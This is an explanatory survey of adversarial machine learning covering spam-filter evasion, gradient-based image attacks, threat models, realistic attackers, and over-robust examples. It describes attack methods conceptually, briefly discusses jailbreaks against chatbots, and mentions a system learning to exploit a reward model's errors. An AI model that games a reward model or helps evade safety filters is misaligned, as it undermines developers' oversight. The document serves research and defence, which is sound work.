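# Adversarial Attacks and Defences in Images, Text and Networks, and Their Uses Outside Security

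## How attacks on classifiers work: from spam filters to neural networks

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when somebody chooses their inputs or training data to make them fail. It grew out of computer security. Email providers began to filter spam with programs that had learned from examples what spam looks like, and spammers rewrote their messages until they got through. Researchers began to describe this contest mathematically in 2004. About ten years later, they found that much the same mathematics applied to neural networks that recognise photographs. A change too small for a person to notice could make a network label almost any picture an ostrich. An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has chosen, usually by a search, so that a model gets it wrong.

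### A spam filter as a sum of weights

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Most classifiers first compute a numerical score, and the label depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Early statistical spam filters gave each word a weight, positive if the word was more common in spam and negative if it was more common in legitimate mail. A message's score was the sum of its words' weights, and the filter blocked the message if the score exceeded the threshold. In a naive Bayes filter, long the most popular kind, a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail.

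In an example with invented weights, a spam filter has a threshold of 2. A message contains "pills" (+2.0), "free" (+1.5) and "order" (+0.5), so it scores 4.0 and the filter blocks it. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and adds "meeting" (−0.9), "attached" (−0.7) and "Thursday" (−0.6) at the bottom. The score drops to 1.8 and the filter lets the message through, although a human reader still sees the same advertisement with three odd words under it.

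Training needs a measure of how wrong the filter is on each example, called the *loss*. The loss is close to zero when the score is well on the correct side of the threshold, and it grows as the score moves toward the wrong side. For a spam message, a common loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score minus the threshold. The original message has m = 2 and a loss of 0.13. Padding it lowers m to −0.2 and raises the loss to 0.80.

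To train the filter, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of how fast the loss rises as each weight rises, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the *input*, which lists how fast the loss rises as each word count or pixel value rises. For the linear filter, this gradient is the list of weights times a common negative factor, so the words to add are those with the most negative weights. A neural network passes its input through many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step between them, so no single list of weights gives the input gradient. But backpropagation, the procedure that makes training practical, also computes this gradient efficiently.

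### The contest with spammers

The padding trick was already common when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled it as a game. The spammer gains 20 units for each message that gets through and loses one for each added word, so he has no reason to add more than 20 words. In a test on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam emails before the spammer adapted and all 481 after his best response. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates the probability that a spammer produced each incoming message by disguising a different one, and this filter missed 93.

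That recovery depends on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the filter can predict exactly how the spammer will respond. When play continued, the two sides did not settle on fixed strategies. Words that the spammer used as padding in one round no longer made spam look legitimate in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and a round later they worked again.

Real spammers cannot read a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the attacker only a test account, which shows whether a message gets through. The attack starts from one blocked and one delivered message and changes the words one at a time until the verdict flips. The message at that point is almost exactly at the threshold, so the verdict after adding any word shows whether that word's weight is positive or negative. For linear filters with yes-or-no features, Lowd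 and Meek proved that a search of this kind can get a spam message through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median number of changed words was between 10 and 34, depending on the filter and the word list. The search required a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, and in 16 to 28 per cent of runs it could not start.

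In Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, adding random dictionary words without any feedback from the filter made a message look *more* like spam, because so much spam already contained random words. Adding words that were much more frequent in ordinary English text than in spam worked far better, and 150 or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the attacker could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. The direction of the change therefore mattered more than its size, as it also does with images.

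### A vocabulary for attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) widened the question from spam to learning systems in general and classified the possible attacks. Its most lasting distinction is between *evasion* (a later name), which alters the inputs of a finished model, as the padded spam does, and *poisoning*, which alters the data a model learns from. If a filter keeps learning from new mail, a spammer can send it thousands of messages full of ordinary business vocabulary until it starts to block business mail. The paper also separated attacks on integrity, which let through something the system should stop, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors of every kind that the system becomes unusable.

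The term *targeted attack* has changed its meaning since Barreno and colleagues used it for an attack aimed at a particular input or a small set of inputs. In later work on images, an attack is *targeted* if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance (for example, a stop sign must be classified as a yield sign) and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) use these later definitions, now the usual ones, in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*. Biggio and Roli (2017) keep the older sense in *Wild Patterns* and warn against mixing the two.

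A *threat model* specifies what an adversary wants, knows and can change. The adversary's knowledge ranges from *white-box* attacks, where the attacker has the whole model including its weights, to *black-box* attacks, where the attacker sees at most its outputs. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess what sort of pictures the training set contained.

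The limit on what the attacker can change is the *budget*, and all the altered versions of an input that fit within it make up the *perturbation set*. For images the budget is usually a limit on one of three norms, which are ways of measuring the size of a list of changes:

- the largest single change to any number (written L∞);
- the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2);
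- the count of entries that changed at all (L0).

Different measures of how much an image has changed can give very different results. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Shifting every number by 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, gives a largest change of 0.03 and a Euclidean length of 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives almost the same Euclidean length, 1.73, but it alters only 3 numbers and gives a largest change of 1.

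### From filters to neural networks

Until about 2013, the evasion literature dealt mostly with linear classifiers, which left open the hope that more complicated models would be safe. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first released in 2013) gave a method for attacking any model whose score has a gradient. The attacker starts from the malicious input and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the "malicious" score fastest, until the score stops falling. If a step takes the input beyond the budget of allowed changes, the attacker moves it back to the edge of that budget. An attacker who lacks the model can collect similar data, label it with the real model's answers, train a surrogate on it and run the same procedure on the surrogate.

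Biggio and colleagues noticed that the descent can lead into regions with no training data, where the score means little, so they added a term that pulls the search towards known legitimate examples. The term seems to have mattered most for neural networks. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), attacks on these had little success without it and a great deal with it, provided that the attacker knew the model. The researchers tested the attack mainly on detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and the nonlinear detectors were vulnerable as well.

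The result that made the subject famous came from image recognition, where two datasets recur throughout the work. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs, trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is a far larger set of ordinary photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, and searched for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would give an image a label of their choosing while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried. In their best-known figure, the network labels every altered picture an ostrich, and the average distortion is about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two brightness steps.

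Random noise harms a classifier far less than changes chosen by a search. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Changes chosen by a search reduced its accuracy to zero, although they were only about one-sixteenth as large as the noise.

They also found that adversarial examples made for one model often cause errors in another, which is called *transfer*. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half caused 5.9 per cent errors on a network of the same design trained on the second, compared with 2.4 per cent for random noise of similar size. This effect was weak, but when they enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error on the second network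 rose to 43 per cent, while noise of that size still caused under 3 per cent. Transfer is why attacks using surrogate models work. It also puzzled theorists, because the two networks had no training images in common.

Biggio and Roli object to dating the whole field from this discovery, and they are right about the history. The new findings were that the change to the input could be invisible and that it worked on models that were then coming into wide use.

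### Why tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the space of images, and that these pockets exist because the networks are so nonlinear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that adversarial examples arise because the networks are too linear.

Their argument starts from a linear model, whose score is the sum of each input number times its weight. Suppose the attacker can change each number by at most ε. The attacker does best by raising every number with a positive weight by ε and lowering every number with a negative weight by ε, so that every change pushes the score the same way. With n numbers and an average weight size of m, the score moves by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed.

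For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each number contributes only about 0.0003 to the change in the score, but 3,072 aligned contributions move the score by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is one contribution times √3,072, or about 0.017. The aligned change is 55 times as large, although each pixel value moves by the same amount in both cases. If the score feeds a logistic function, the aligned change lowers a probability of 60 per cent to about 36, while the random one leaves it at 59.6. The ratio between the two score changes is √n whatever the size of the weights, so it grows with the image and reaches almost 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

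A neural network has no fixed weights on its pixels, but its input gradient plays the same part for small changes. This gives the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues called the *fast gradient sign method*:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

Here x is the image, J is the loss for the correct label and ∇ₓ J is the gradient of that loss with respect to x. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. The attack needs only one pass of backpropagation, whereas the earlier method needed a long numerical search. Repeating the step several times makes the attack stronger. Training on the altered images is a defence.

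For a linear model the method is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, was 98.4 per cent. Its *robust accuracy*, the share still correct after a stated attack within a stated budget, was 1 per cent at ε = 0.25. A change of that size is large and visible, but they defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. A neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Another network misclassified 87 per cent of altered CIFAR-10 images.

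The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If an attack depends on the direction of the change rather than on reaching an exact point, any model whose gradient points roughly the same way will make errors on the same altered image, and models that learn the same task should have similar gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving one network's adversarial examples to two simpler models. When both the network and a linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for the network and a strongly nonlinear model. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for linearity as a major cause of transfer, but did not claim that it explains every shared mistake.

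It is less certain how well the linear account fits real networks. Many modern networks are made of linear pieces, and a program can compute exactly where each piece ends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) did so along the line from an original image to its gradient-sign version. The line crossed many pieces, and gradient-sign directions tended to cross more of them than random directions did. This contradicts the assumption that a network is linear in the region an attack covers. The arithmetic for linear models still holds, and the one-step attack still works because it only requires the loss to keep rising along the chosen direction, even if the rise isn't linear.

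## Who the adversary is: attacker, worst case or something else

The spammer who padded his messages with harmless words wanted to sell something. Only researchers stood to gain from a network that labelled photographs as ostriches, because they wanted to know why it did so. Both cases have an "adversary", and the same search can be used in both, but we may learn very little about one kind of adversary from a result about another.

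### Five meanings of the word

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three common reasons for studying robustness. The first is to defend a system against someone who will attack it. The second is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case, whether or not anybody attacks it. Random testing is bad at this. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. A deliberate search may find it quickly, and if a strong search finds nothing, random events probably won't cause a failure either. The third reason is to compare models with people. Image classifiers match people's accuracy on many standard tasks, yet small changes to an image can reduce their accuracy to that of random guessing, so robustness measures a kind of progress that standard accuracy does not.

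In *adversarial training*, the adversary is a step in the training program that searches for altered inputs to raise the model's error, and the model then trains on them. These "attacks" are useful if they make the finished model better. An adversary can also be someone affected by a model, who changes their clothes, car or data because they object to what the model does with them. This person may see the model as the threat, even if its operator sees them as an attacker.

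Finally, the adversary can be an optimiser, a process that searches for whatever a model scores highly. Such a search tends to find the model's mistakes even when nobody intends it to. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) lists better optimisation, alongside security, as one reason for wanting robust models. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* applies the idea to AI systems that learn with help from other AI systems, where the main system may learn to exploit the helper's errors, as can happen with the reward models discussed later.

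| Adversary | What it may change | What counts as success | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a harmful goal | Anything within reach at a bearable cost, including parts of the system outside the model | The goal itself, such as delivered spam | Cost and success rate of the cheapest attack on the whole system |
| A worst case for testing | The input, within a stated perturbation set | One wrong answer within the set | Robust accuracy, or a proof that no change in the set alters the answer |
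| A training device | Training inputs, within a budget the trainer picks | A higher loss during training | The finished model's accuracy on the inputs it will meet |
| A person affected by the model | Their own appearance, property or data | The model fails to identify or profile them | How often this works in real conditions, including after the operator responds |
| An optimiser | The outputs that the model scores | A high score without the quality it should reflect | Quality, judged independently of the score |

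Carlini and colleagues insist that claims of robustness need a threat model even when security is not the motive. Without one, a claim is either impossible to disprove or so loose that anyone can disprove it by changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog.

### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined the security motive, starting from the premise that a paper claiming to improve security should describe a plausible attacker, with at least one real system as an example. They exempted research with other aims, such as better generalisation.

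They then spelled out the rules that well over fifty papers had followed, often without stating them. The attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it only within a small budget, and wins if the model mislabels the result. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers must make changes nobody can notice, and found no convincing case. The attackers they did find had more freedom:

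- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop it, add a border or film a television screen. The viewers are on the streamer's side and will put up with a worse picture.
- People banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
- Spammers and malware authors can write anything that still delivers the advertisement or does the damage. They have no reason to start from a randomly chosen message or program.
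- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything at all.

Subtlety may still help these attackers, since a hidden attack is easier to deny and may work for longer. But if no invisible change works, they can make a visible one or start from a different input, and a defence that covers only invisible changes doesn't prevent them from doing so.

An attacker may have easier options than an adversarial example. The most common motivating story in this literature is a vandal who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. A subtle adversarial sign takes expertise to make and may not work on the model in the car. The vandal could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Either requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so engineers already have to build cars that can cope with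 a missing stop sign. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras is better off putting mud on the number plate than using a plate designed to be misread, because a misreading would only prompt a human review.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should either study attackers with realistic freedom or present work on small changes as machine-learning research, without making a security claim. Their weakest premise is that they looked for an example and found none. The five researchers may have missed one, and they accept that a case could still turn up. Their point about effort is harder to rebut, because it would apply even to an attacker who preferred to be subtle.

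Goodfellow, one of the five, also helped to design a contest that dropped the small-change rule. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest in which a model has to tell birds from bicycles. The model may decline to answer when unsure, but it must get at least 80 per cent of a set of ordinary images right. Attackers can see the whole model and may submit any picture that human judges unanimously call a bird or a bicycle. A defence fails if it makes one confident mistake, and the first to last 90 days wins. Attackers may also guess at images that might confuse the model, because the organisers wanted to rule out accidental errors as well as malicious ones.

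### The test set attack

Gilmer and colleagues suggested testing any proposed set of rules by asking whether the attacker could win without changing anything. In their *test set attack*, the attacker submits unaltered inputs of the kind in the test set and waits for a mistake. Every defended model they surveyed made some mistakes on ordinary test data, so this attack works on all of them. Many of the defences also raised the error on ordinary data, which makes those models easier to attack this way than undefended ones.

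A model with 99.5 per cent clean accuracy makes one mistake in 200 ordinary inputs on average, and a model with 93.6 per cent makes one in about 16. An attacker who tries 20 independent ordinary inputs has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake in the first model and a 73 per cent chance in the second. Some people look for such mistakes for fun. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a picture contains a hot dog, posted its mistakes online, including pictures of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

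Gilmer and colleagues argued that anyone who doesn't know what attackers can do should treat a loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security. Goodfellow disagreed in a subsection of the same paper, arguing that the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and transfer them from one model to another. The fast gradient sign method produces only one altered image for each original, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet that image fools most undefended models. An attacker would prefer this reliable method to a larger number of scattered errors. Goodfellow thought the test set should resemble the conditions of use, with attackers present some of the time.

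That is a fair objection to counting errors, but it doesn't answer the stop-sign argument, because a reliable method is of little use to an attacker who has an easier one.

### Is resistance to small changes at least necessary?

Carlini and colleagues concede that limits on the size of a change reflect real threats poorly. They still defend the work because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too, and because a precisely defined problem allows careful progress. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise describe robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

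The argument holds when the attacker can make small changes. Anyone who can upload an arbitrary image can upload a slightly altered one, so a model that resists everything this person can do must also resist small changes. The argument is weaker when the attacker can't set the pixels directly, as when a moving car's camera captures a painted sign. Even where resisting small changes is necessary for complete security, it may be a poor place to start. A secure house needs a strong door, but strengthening the door won't reduce burglaries much if burglars come in through the window.

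Gilmer and colleagues used MNIST's handwritten digits to show that resisting limited per-pixel changes is not sufficient to protect a model from other changes. They took the strongest defence then known, which had held up against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the rest of the background without limit. The digits remained readable, but the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, without access to the model's weights, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error.

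### When a defended model is the better choice

Goodfellow's proposal to test under realistic conditions leads to a simple calculation. Suppose that an undefended model gets 99.5 per cent of ordinary inputs right and none of the attacked ones, while a defended model gets 93.6 and 75.28 per cent (the figures come from image benchmarks discussed in a later section). If a share *p* of all inputs is attacked, the two overall accuracies are:

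undefended: 99.5 × (1 − p)

defended: 93.6 × (1 − p) + 75.28 × p

The defended model loses 5.9 points on each ordinary input and gains 75.28 on each attacked one. The two models are equal when 5.9 × (1 − p) = 75.28 × p, which gives

p = 5.9 / (5.9 + 75.28) ≈ 0.073.

So the defended model is the better choice if attackers supply more than about 7.3 per cent of the inputs.

This result assumes that every error does equal harm and that attacks always succeed against the undefended model. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to about 0.8 per cent. If attacks only reduce the undefended model's accuracy to 50 per cent, the threshold rises to about 19 per cent. The calculation also assumes that attackers stay within the budget the defence was built for. Against someone who knocks the sign over or runs the test set attack, the defended model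 has no advantage at any value of *p*.

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a plot of this kind from Kannan and colleagues, with a threshold of 7.1 per cent. The defence trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 0.7 per cent to 27.9. A few months later, in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran the attack for up to 1,000 steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. If that figure is right, the defence does not improve accuracy under attack, and no realistic share of attackers would justify it. Kannan and colleagues replied that their own numbers came from different models, which they had not released. Because the threshold is calculated from accuracy under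 attack, an error in measuring that accuracy makes the threshold wrong too.

### Real attacks up to 2026

The calculation depends on how often attackers appear and what they do. The most detailed evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might be adversarial examples.

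The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. Phishers had restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped it on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. None of this suggests that anyone had computed a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't rule it out from the pages alone. Their sample also contains only pages that made the detector uncertain, so it would miss any page that fooled the detector completely.

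In phishing and spam, attackers may well supply more than 7.3 per cent of the inputs. But a model trained to resist tiny pixel changes offers no particular protection against a missing logo. The classifier is also rarely the only obstacle. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of spam defence at Facebook, which check for automation, fake accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), which draws on tests of deployed systems, reports that attackers have methods besides adversarial examples.

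Apruzzese and colleagues note that Gilmer and colleagues wrote mostly about computer vision and about papers from before 2018. Since then, researchers have fooled commercial products. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving, which its authors call the first success of this kind against a commercial system. A broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that published attacks worked every time against some functions of some commercial systems but did much worse overall than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember where they have seen a sign, so hiding it for part of the approach isn't enough. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*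 (September 2026) reported that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge the distance to an obstacle.

All of these were demonstrations by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed a list of supposedly real-world attacks and found that many were carried out by academics, would not have achieved a real attacker's goal, or posed a risk that ordinary security measures would have mostly removed. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers also fooled a classifier that Google uses in production, and they accept that a real attacker might try random changes and keep the best ones instead of computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still finds no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients against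 systems that detect network intrusions, though it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for this rather than a new survey.

Some of the clearest recent attempts to defeat a camera with a computed pattern come from people who object to surveillance. *Project noRecognition* (Paganini, 2026) describes researchers who tested 31 million patterns against surveillance software. It reports promising results in simulation but a considerable gap between simulation and real use. In August 2026 a security researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern to confuse roadside cameras from the company Flock, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). A later section covers people with similar motives who alter their data before a model can learn from it.

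It is now clear that adversarial examples can defeat commercial products. There is still almost no evidence that criminals use small, computed changes to inputs, although simpler forms of evasion are common.

Chatbots have changed the question more than any of these cases. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer forbids. The user can type anything, because a forbidden answer is forbidden whatever the question was. This is close to the freedom that Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to assume, but Rando and colleagues argue that it has made progress harder to measure, because there is no budget under which two defences can be compared on equal terms. Success is also hard to define. A model that repeats a harmful sentence on request has produced harmful text but revealed no new weakness, and few people can judge whether instructions for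 a bomb would work. Rando and colleagues add that attacks written by people still did better than automated searches, so a defender could not rely on a program to find the worst case.

### Errors with no attacker

Small changes that nobody designed can also cause errors. Diatoms are microscopic algae that biologists count to judge water quality. In one experiment, researchers fixed a camera to a microscope and filmed a motionless diatom, so that the frames differed only by the camera's noise. A neural network trained to find and name diatoms confused two types, *Cymbella* and *Cocconeis*, in 33 of 90 frames. A deliberate attack caused errors in 69 of the 90 and needed smaller changes than the noise had made. In webcam footage of a ballpoint pen, an ImageNet classifier's top prediction was "revolver" in 60 per cent of the frames.

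The researchers called these images natural adversarial examples, but they had searched for them, moving the pen until the label began to flicker and looking by hand for suitable spots on the microscope slide. The 33 errors therefore show that camera noise can change an answer, but not how often a biologist would encounter this. Noise is also much easier to deal with than an attacker. The network was right in 57 of the 90 frames, so a majority vote over the video would have given the correct name, whereas an attacker could have altered every frame.

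## What counts as a small change to an image, a sentence or a graph

Most robustness tests count an error whenever the model's answer to an altered input differs from the original label. That is fair only if the correct answer is still the same after the change, a condition called *label preservation*. The condition held in 90 frames of microscope footage of a diatom, which never moved, so its correct name stayed the same. Most tests have no such guarantee, yet nearly every figure for robust accuracy depends on label preservation, and researchers have often assumed it without checking.

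A change can preserve the label and still be obvious. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with clearly visible, semi-transparent geometric patterns. Six people who sorted the pictures into ten classes averaged more than 93 per cent accuracy at every pattern strength, while most of the five image models tested often did much worse even with the faintest pattern. An attacker needs to hide a change only when there is somebody to hide it from, so Gilmer and colleagues distinguished changes that nobody can detect from changes that only preserve the content, as in the illegal boxing stream.

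Depending on the task, a change that preserves a passage's meaning can still change its correct label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" hardly alters what a passage means, but it can change the correct label.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

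*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) makes the hidden condition explicit with a *reference classifier*, whose output is taken as the correct answer. Its definitions are for graphs, but the same conditions work for any kind of input. Let f be the model, g the reference classifier, x the original input and x′ an altered version from the perturbation set. In both cases, the model must be right about the original input, so f(x) = g(x).

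- x′ is an **adversarial example** if g(x′) = g(x) but f(x′) ≠ f(x). The correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes.
- x′ is an **over-robust example** if g(x′) ≠ g(x) but f(x′) = f(x). The correct answer changes and the model's answer stays the same.

Suppose a program labels temperatures "cold" or "hot". The correct boundary is 20 degrees, but the program has learned 22, and the adversary may shift a reading by up to 3 degrees. If the adversary lowers a reading of 23 to 21, the correct answer is still "hot" but the program switches to "cold", so this is an adversarial example. If the adversary raises a reading of 19 to 21, the correct answer becomes "hot" but the program still answers "cold", so this is an over-robust example. The program is wrong about 21 degrees in both cases, but an ordinary robustness test records a failure when the search starts from 23 and a success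 when it starts from 19. If the data contained no readings between 20 and 25, a search for adversarial examples would never find the mistake.

A program that answers "cold" to everything has no adversarial examples, because its answer never changes. If 95 of 100 test readings are cold, its clean accuracy and its robust accuracy are both 95 per cent. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) noted in a footnote that a constant classifier is robust but inaccurate. The definition of over-robustness covers this fault directly, because every cold reading that the adversary can push past 20 degrees yields an over-robust example.

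The usual scoring can also penalise a perfect program. If the correct boundary is exactly 20 degrees, the program should change its answer when 19 becomes 21, but the test counts this as an error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) raised this problem with the common definitions and favoured comparing the model's answer with the correct answer for the *altered* input. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) also changed the definition of an adversarial perturbation, mainly for images, in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. Gosch and colleagues adopted the idea of a reference classifier from that paper and added the opposite case, in which the model keeps its answer when the correct answer changes.

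All of this requires a reference classifier. For images and text, researchers can ask people for the right answer. People cannot determine it by looking at a large graph, so Gosch and colleagues used artificial graphs for which they could calculate it.

### Images: changes within the budget that people can see

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) had already described over-robustness in images under the name *excessive invariance*. In its opening example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 from the MNIST dataset into a 5, but an excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3.

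Their program made such images automatically by taking a digit and searching for the closest image of a different digit, using small shifts and rotations to line the two up. When the budget limited the number of changed pixels, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters, such as the strokes that separate an 8 from a 3. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

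Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues counted a label as changed if at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on a new digit. The label changed for 55 of the 100 images in which the program had altered a limited number of pixels, typically about 25. When the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the label changed for 21 of 100 images, and at 0.4 it changed for 37. At 0.4, the label changed for 88 per cent of the handmade images. Ordinary disagreement can't explain these results, because all the raters gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

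A limit of 0.4 is generous, because it lets the attacker lower ink from 1 to 0.6 and raise blank paper from 0 to 0.4, which shrinks the contrast between them from 1 to 0.2. Researchers had treated robustness at this limit as an achievement. For at least 87 per cent of the MNIST test images, one published model had a *certificate* at 0.4, which is a proof that no change within the perturbation set alters the model's answer for a given input. On the 100 automatically altered images, this model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the human raters' labels only 63 per cent of the time (60 in the paper's introduction). On the handmade images, it matched them 12 per cent of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the model keeps its answer, which is wrong for many of these images because people no longer see the original digit.

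Defences made this error more common. On the images at 0.4 that people now read as a different digit, an undefended network agreed with them 51 per cent of the time, while five defended models agreed between 8 and 27 per cent of the time. Models trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less. A cautious budget did not avoid the problem completely, because even models trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

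A model can learn to ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still do well on ordinary MNIST tests. MNIST digits are centred and upright, and their pixels are almost all either ink or blank, so shapes between two digits are rare. A model can then rely on clues that people would not use, such as the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 even after changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but models trained against large changes still agreed with people less often than the undefended network did.

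A distance measure would remove this difficulty if it placed every picture of a 3 closer to all other 3s than to any 5, and likewise for every other class. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Anyone who had it could always label a new image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. A simple formula is therefore unlikely to admit all harmless changes and exclude all others.

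Their experiments cover only MNIST, where the allowed changes are much larger than those researchers use for colour photographs. They do show that the same mismatch exists in photographs. Pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible, but a model that ignored all changes of this size would also have to ignore the pineapple.

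*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence from a standard photographic benchmark that a change within the usual limit can alter what people see in an image. The team trained the most robust CIFAR-10 model then known and attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value. The model classified 73.71 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack and got 2,629 wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify these 2,629 attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label or one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid. In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model,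 so the attack seems to have produced a picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

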